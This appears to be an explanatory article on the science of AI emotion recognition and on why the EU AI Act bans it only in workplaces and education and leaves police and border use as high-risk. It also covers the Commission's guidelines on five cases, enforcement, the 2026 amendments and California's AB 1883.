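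Khan and Stinson also judged that 46.5% of the pictures in a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% in one from RAF-DB were posed, although both collections are supposed to show natural expressions. This matters because people who pose an emotion come much closer to the textbook face than people who feel it. The percentages are rough because the researchers relied on signs such as studio lighting, plain backgrounds and recognisable actors, and counted a smile as genuine if the cheeks were raised. Barrett and colleagues report that people can raise their cheeks on purpose, so the true share of posed pictures may be higher.

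### Airports and borders

Campaigners also pointed to two government projects that tried to detect bad intentions. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security introduced Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which trained airport officers to look for signs of stress, fear and deception in travellers, including very brief "micro-expressions". Marda and Jakubowska report that the programme created a risk of racial profiling and that even some of the trained officers thought it lacked scientific validity. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended limiting SPOT's funding for lack of scientific evidence.

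SPOT used human observers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a computer can measure a face. But a computer built on the same theory would also have no way to determine what an expression meant, even if it detected micro-expressions that officers missed.

iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded project that the coalition cited in its campaign material, used software. It was meant to judge from travellers' faces whether they were lying during border questioning. The plan was to run pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*

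Detecting lies in this way requires two uncertain inferences, from the face to an emotion and from the emotion to a lie. An asylum seeker telling the truth may be terrified of the officer, of being sent back, or of the machine. As EPIC notes, a system that identifies an emotion correctly may still be unable to identify its cause.

Outsiders could not properly check how the project had dealt with such problems. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused access to documents about iBorderCtrl to protect commercial interests. Companies often have good reasons to keep technical details private, but iBorderCtrl was a publicly funded system for judging people's honesty at a border, and the secrecy left the public with little evidence that it worked beyond the developers' claims.

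### Evidence that expressions do carry information

Some emotion researchers are more optimistic than Barrett. In a commentary published with her review, Jessica Tracy of the University of British Columbia and her co-authors argued that expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one. They wanted researchers to study the face together with the voice, head and body, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

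Alan Cowen, a psychologist who founded the emotion-AI company Hume AI, has led some of the largest studies of this kind. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), his team used neural networks to measure facial movements in 45,231 videos of people's reactions, mainly from North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences, twice the number of emotions on Ekman's original list.

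These results are good evidence that faces reveal something about feelings, but weaker evidence that a product can judge individuals. A pattern that is clear across 45,000 videos can still be a poor guide to what one employee feels at a given moment, just as height differs between men and women on average but does not reliably reveal a person's sex. The study also leaves out remote societies, where Barrett and colleagues found the least support for universal expressions.

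Barrett and colleagues do not rule out better systems. They suggest recording each person's face, voice, posture and bodily changes in many situations, along with what is happening around them, and learning how that person expresses emotion. General-purpose AI models that process video, sound and text together can already use some of this context. Such a model could take into account that a customer is shouting at the waiter, which a classifier trained on cropped faces cannot. But if developers score the model against annotators' labels, a high score will again show only that it agrees with the annotators.

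The proposal would also reduce people's privacy. A system that needs months of recordings of someone's face, body and surroundings may be more accurate than one that needs a single photograph, but it is far more intrusive.

### Could it ever work?

Coalition members disagreed about what the scientific evidence showed. Access Now was open to exceptions if someone proved that a system worked. Marda and Jakubowska rejected waiting for better accuracy, because these technologies "by definition, will never do what they claim to do".

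Access Now's position fits the evidence better. Studies of past and present systems cannot show that no future system will succeed, and nothing in the definition of emotion recognition makes it impossible. The best argument for "never", that nobody has an independent measure of emotion against which to check the software, is too strong because it would also mean that a friend or a therapist could never recognise someone's feelings. If a system's results regularly matched what people said they felt when they spoke in private and had no reason to lie, that would be reasonable evidence that it worked for those people in that setting.

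People have good reason to hide their feelings from an employer or a border guard, so evidence from willing volunteers would not show that emotion recognition software works in those settings.

### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Opponents of a ban saw a contradiction in the campaigners' case. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI 'emotion recognition' capability, fearing abuse* argues that critics cannot call the technology both ineffective and an invasion of privacy, because a system that can't detect feelings can't expose them.

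A system that guesses at random does not reveal anyone's inner life, but it still has to record people's faces or voices, and someone may act on its guesses. Access Now gives the example of police who use emotion recognition to pick out "aggressive" people at a protest and detain them before they have done anything. Some would be detained because the software misclassifies them, and even those it classifies correctly would be detained for being angry, which is not a crime.

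People may also change their behaviour because they think the system is monitoring them. Access Now cites cameras in a Canon office that let only smiling workers into certain rooms. Software can detect a smile quite well, so better accuracy would not help these workers. They would object to their employer requiring them to look cheerful.

The campaigners connected such harms to several legal rights, most ambitiously freedom of thought. Access Now relies on the lawyer Susie Alegre's argument that emotion recognition violates this right, and points out that the right is absolute. Governments may restrict privacy for a good enough reason, but no reason can justify interfering with what someone thinks. If Alegre is correct, even a perfectly accurate system that prevented attacks would be unlawful.

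People guess each other's feelings all day without violating anyone's rights, which is a difficulty for the freedom-of-thought argument against emotion recognition. A manager who notices that an employee looks upset has not interfered with her thoughts. Software differs because it can watch every employee continuously, keep a record and affect their pay, and because employees can't easily refuse it. These differences are serious, but they have more to do with privacy and power than with thought, and the law allows governments to weigh privacy against other interests. The freedom-of-thought argument is more convincing when an authority tries to extract something a person has chosen to keep to herself, or punishes her for a feeling.

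Marda and Jakubowska also invoke the right against self-incrimination. A suspect can refuse to answer a question, but she cannot stop her pulse from rising or her face from moving when she hears it. If police treated those signals as an answer, her right to silence would protect her much less. More accurate software would make this problem worse, because it would reveal more of what she had chosen not to say.

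Their case centres on dignity. They argue that emotion recognition sorts people into arbitrary categories that concern the most intimate parts of their lives. They add that people "have no way to disprove" what it reports about them, so the authority's version becomes the truth. Both points depend partly on the science. Categories that matched what people felt would be less arbitrary, and an appeal body could examine a system with a known error rate. But an individual would still struggle to show that the system was wrong about her, because her evidence is her own account of her feelings, which the authority has already decided not to trust.

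Together, these objections support a ban most strongly where one side has power over the other, as with employers, schools, police and border authorities. They are weaker against a device that someone chooses to use on herself and can switch off.

### Medical and assistive uses

Supporters of the technology say it could help people. EPIC notes that companies already offer it in healthcare, and that developers often want it to prompt a humane response, such as sending help to someone in distress. A nurse cannot watch every patient at once, and some patients cannot describe how they feel. For them, even an unreliable alert might be better than none, provided it only prompted someone to check on them.

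Access Now answered in 2021 that patients needed protection from a product that did not work. This is persuasive for diagnosis, where a wrong result could lead to the wrong treatment, but less so for an alert that a nurse can check within a minute. The main danger with alerts is that a hospital would employ fewer nurses and trust the alerts, so that a patient who suffered without making the expected face would get no help.

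An autistic person might want assistive glasses that label the expressions of people around her, and the amendment paper Access Now helped draft in 2022 would have allowed some aids for disabled people. But Barrett and colleagues report that teaching autistic people to recognise the standard expressions does not transfer well to everyday life. Glasses that apply the same standard expressions could mislead their wearer too, by labelling a scowling colleague as angry when he is only thinking. The people she looks at may also not have agreed to the analysis.

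Autistic people also have more to lose than most if others use the technology on them. Marda and Jakubowska warn that neurodiverse people are especially exposed to discrimination because their expressions may not match a developer's idea of how an emotion looks. A woman who chose to wear such glasses to help her in a job interview could fail it because the employer's software misread her own face.

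## How the emotion recognition ban came to cover only work and education

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no ban on emotion recognition. Two years later the European Parliament voted to ban it in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, so police and border authorities, whose decisions can deprive people of their liberty, may still use it.

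### From no ban to a ban in four settings

Parliament gave the proposal to its Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees. The two MEPs in charge, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, released a draft report on 20 April 2022. They proposed banning predictive policing aimed at individuals, but not emotion recognition. In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, campaigners welcomed the draft's wider definition of emotion recognition but asked for the practice to be banned, along with a separate ban on "AI polygraphs" in migration.

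The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, also without a ban. It added "psychological states" to the definition but otherwise kept the Commission's notice requirements for most users and high-risk duties for police and border authorities.

By then MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments, and the political groups spent months bargaining over them. On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted a negotiating position that included the ban in four settings. They voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament did the same on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

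Both votes were on the whole text, so they don't show how many MEPs supported this clause. The best-known dispute before the June vote doesn't show this either, because it was about live facial recognition. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, tried to reopen the committees' deal on biometric surveillance to get exceptions for that technology.

The clause that the European Parliament adopted had no exceptions, although MEPs exempted approved therapeutic uses from their ban on biometric categorisation. Read literally, the clause would have stopped a company doctor from using even a proven device to treat an employee. MEPs also extended the definition of emotion recognition to "thoughts" and "states of mind", but negotiators later removed these words. They kept a less noticed change by Parliament, which moved most other emotion recognition into the high-risk tier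 from one that required only a notice.

### How much the campaign influenced Parliament

EDRi described the June vote as "the culmination of years of work" by the 80 groups in Reclaim Your Face, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023). The documents support only part of the campaign's own account.

The best evidence for it is in the recital that Parliament wrote to justify the ban, which lists three shortcomings of emotion recognition: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are the three tests in Barrett and colleagues' review, in the same order. Campaigners relied on that review more than on any other research, so they probably helped bring it to MEPs' attention. But it was also the best-known review on the subject, and a parliamentary adviser could easily have found it without them.

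The wider definition is weaker evidence of the coalition's influence than it looks, because Parliament's term, "biometric-based data", was in use before coalition members published an almost identical one in their amendment papers in May 2022. The legal scholars Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller had recommended it in a study for Parliament in August 2021, and Benifei and Tudorache had used it in their April 2022 draft.

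The data protection bodies' influence is easier to trace, because MEPs added a formal reference to the Joint Opinion at the start of the Act. Cautious MEPs could also support a ban more comfortably once these bodies had asked for one. But the Joint Opinion had been public for ten months when the April 2022 draft appeared without a ban, so it was not enough by itself. The campaigners lobbied heavily in the following months, so they plausibly contributed to the change.

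The campaign had few declared allies in Parliament. Its website lists four MEPs as supporters, two from the Greens/EFA group and two from The Left, and none from the three largest groups. The majority therefore had to come from MEPs who had not signed up. The four settings also match neither the full ban campaigners wanted nor the regulators' version, which had exceptions for health and research. The list looks like a compromise between political groups.

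The trade unions' influence is hard to separate from the campaign's because UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, was one of the campaign's partners. Parliament added a provision that lets member states keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the provision is still in Article 2 of the Act. It closely fits the unions' interests, but it doesn't show who persuaded MEPs to include workplaces in the ban.

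### The December 2023 deal

The last round of the trilogue ran from 6 December 2023 to late on 8 December. Police use of AI was one of the last issues settled. The negotiators kept the emotion recognition ban for workplaces and education, dropped it for police and borders, and added an exception for medical or safety reasons.

The talks were closed, so the published texts show what each institution gave up but not who argued for what. The governments' negotiating position had included no ban on emotion recognition, so the pressure to shorten the list almost certainly came from them. Press reports named France as the most insistent on exemptions for police and national security, though they mostly concerned facial recognition. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi wrote in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) that industry and conservative lawmakers had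 opposed banning any AI systems.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it unanimously that May. Again, neither held a separate vote on the emotion recognition clause.

Jakubowska complained that the Act "shockingly allows states to use" emotion recognition in policing and at borders. This slightly overstates what the Act permits. Under recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful under other EU or national laws, and the recital mentions polygraphs and emotion detection as examples. A border authority still needs a separate legal basis, but if it has one, the Act's ban on emotion recognition will not prevent it from using such a system.

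### Do the reasons for the ban stop at work and school?

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits companies and public bodies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The legislators explained in recital 44 that they had serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They were also concerned that such intrusive technology, combined with the imbalance of power at work and in education, could lead to unfair treatment.

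The scientific doubts about emotion recognition apply everywhere. If a scowl is a poor sign of anger in an office, it is just as poor at passport control, where officers meet people from many more cultures. The imbalance of power is usually greater at a border than at work or school, since an asylum seeker who refuses to cooperate may lose her chance of protection.

The drafting history suggests that the negotiators added the second reason, the imbalance of power, to fit a list of settings they had already shortened. Parliament's 2023 recital relied on the scientific doubts and the risk of abuse, and applied them to all four settings. The phrase "imbalance of power" appears only in the final version, where it refers to work and education alone.

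Governments did not publish a detailed defence of this distinction. When the Council announced the December deal, it said its changes on policing in general were needed to preserve the authorities' ability to use AI in their work. A defender of treating police and borders differently would probably argue that an employer who cannot measure staff moods loses very little, whereas a border officer who misses a trafficker or an attacker may put lives at risk, so even a weak signal could be worth having. The defender could add that police and border authorities answer to courts, that the high-risk rules would require them to use tested systems with human oversight, and that a ban would prevent them from adopting a better system if someone built one.

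The argument about high stakes depends on how many travellers are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100,000 travellers intend to commit a serious crime, and a system correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. It would flag eight of the ten and miss two, and it would also flag almost 20,000 innocent travellers. Officers would have to question about 2,500 people to find each one who intended a serious crime. An accuracy of 80% is also generous, given the evidence on emotion recognition.

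The argument about safeguards is better, but it supports a ban with exceptions more than no ban. The legislators wrote that kind of rule for live facial recognition by police, with a list of permitted purposes and prior approval for each use. They could have done the same for emotion recognition and required evidence that a system worked before anyone used it on travellers.

The ban probably leaves out police and border authorities because national governments run them, and the Act could not pass without those governments' agreement. National security doesn't explain the omission, because Article 2 already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ban at the border would have affected routine questioning of travellers and asylum seekers.

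### Five cases under the Commission guidelines

A small change in how someone uses a technology can move it to a different legal category. The table shows how the Act applies to five cases, based on the Commission's interpretation in its 2025 guidelines.

| Use | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores a call-centre worker's anger from her voice | Banned | It infers an employee's emotions from biometric data |
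| The same software scores the caller's anger | High-risk | The caller is a customer, not a worker or student |
| Software scores the mood of the worker's typed chats | Outside the definition of emotion recognition | The content of a text is not biometric data |
| An alarm detects that a lorry driver is falling asleep | Outside the definition of emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
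| A lie detector assesses asylum seekers at a border | High-risk | The ban does not cover borders, and the high-risk list includes lie detectors used by border authorities |

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment, so an employer cannot analyse a job applicant's voice for emotion. It allows a call centre to use emotion recognition software purely to train a worker, provided that the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the worker's assessment or promotion. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company meets these conditions.

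The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow. The Commission takes safety to mean protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. It also does not accept general monitoring of stress or burnout as a medical reason, so an employer cannot keep the software by calling it a wellbeing programme.

A call centre may analyse a caller's emotions, but the worker's voice is on the same call. In a similar example, where shops watch customers for signs of an impending robbery, the Commission requires that the system not track employees. The call centre would therefore have to separate the two voices. Even then, a manager could rank workers by how angry their callers sounded and base bonuses on the ranking. The ban would probably not apply, because the system would not analyse the workers' own emotions, but the Act's high-risk list does cover systems that evaluate workers' performance.

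Data protection law already gives callers some protection, so emotion recognition that the AI Act does not ban can still be illegal under the GDPR. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls.

The Commission's position that the ban does not cover typed chats is the most open to challenge. Article 5(1)(f) refers to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission bases the limit to biometric data on recital 44 and on the definition of an emotion recognition system, which, as Osborne Clarke shows, legislators left unchanged in 2026. A court could follow the article's wording and apply the ban to text as well. Under the Commission's reading, an employer may not use software to infer anger from a worker's voice but may use it to infer anger from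 what she writes in messages, which a general-purpose chatbot can do without special equipment. The ban would apply if the software inferred anger from the rhythm of her typing, because that is behavioural data.

It makes sense for the ban not to cover the fatigue alarm, because a sleeping lorry driver can kill people and EU vehicle rules require drowsiness warnings in new vehicles. If the same camera also detected anger, the haulage company would be using emotion recognition on an employee and would need to show that the purpose was safety.

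The border lie detector will eventually have to meet the high-risk requirements, including registration in an EU database, but border and police authorities register their systems in a non-public section. Outsiders struggled to find out how iBorderCtrl worked, and now they may not even learn that a similar system is in use.

### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* explains. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Authorities could impose these fines from 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a state school may face a large fine in one country and none in another.

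No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(f) by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that employers are complying, because a worker may never learn that software is scoring her voice. National authorities have also been slow to start, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* acknowledges in its recitals that there were delays in setting up the national bodies the Act needs. Regulators have done more to explain the rules than to enforce them. The Commission has issued guidelines, and the Dutch data protection authority consulted the public on the ban in late 2024 and warned in July 2025 that emotion recognition rests on disputed assumptions.

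The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act with effect from 27 July, left the emotion recognition ban unchanged. Lawmakers did not use it to reconsider whether the ban should cover police and border authorities. They did add bans to Article 5 on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The additions show that lawmakers are willing to extend the list of bans when they see a new danger, and the Commission must keep that list under review.

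The new dates matter more for the uses that the ban does not cover. The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. That duty still has an exception for law enforcement.

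This weakens the governments' best argument, which was that the high-risk safeguards would make a ban on police and border use unnecessary. Those safeguards will not apply for another year. Until then, a border authority with a legal basis for using a lie detector can do so without them, although data protection law and fundamental rights still apply.

California has since passed a workplace ban that is wider than the AI Act's in one respect. AB 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that these include tools that collect workers' communications, so the law could also cover typed chats. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.
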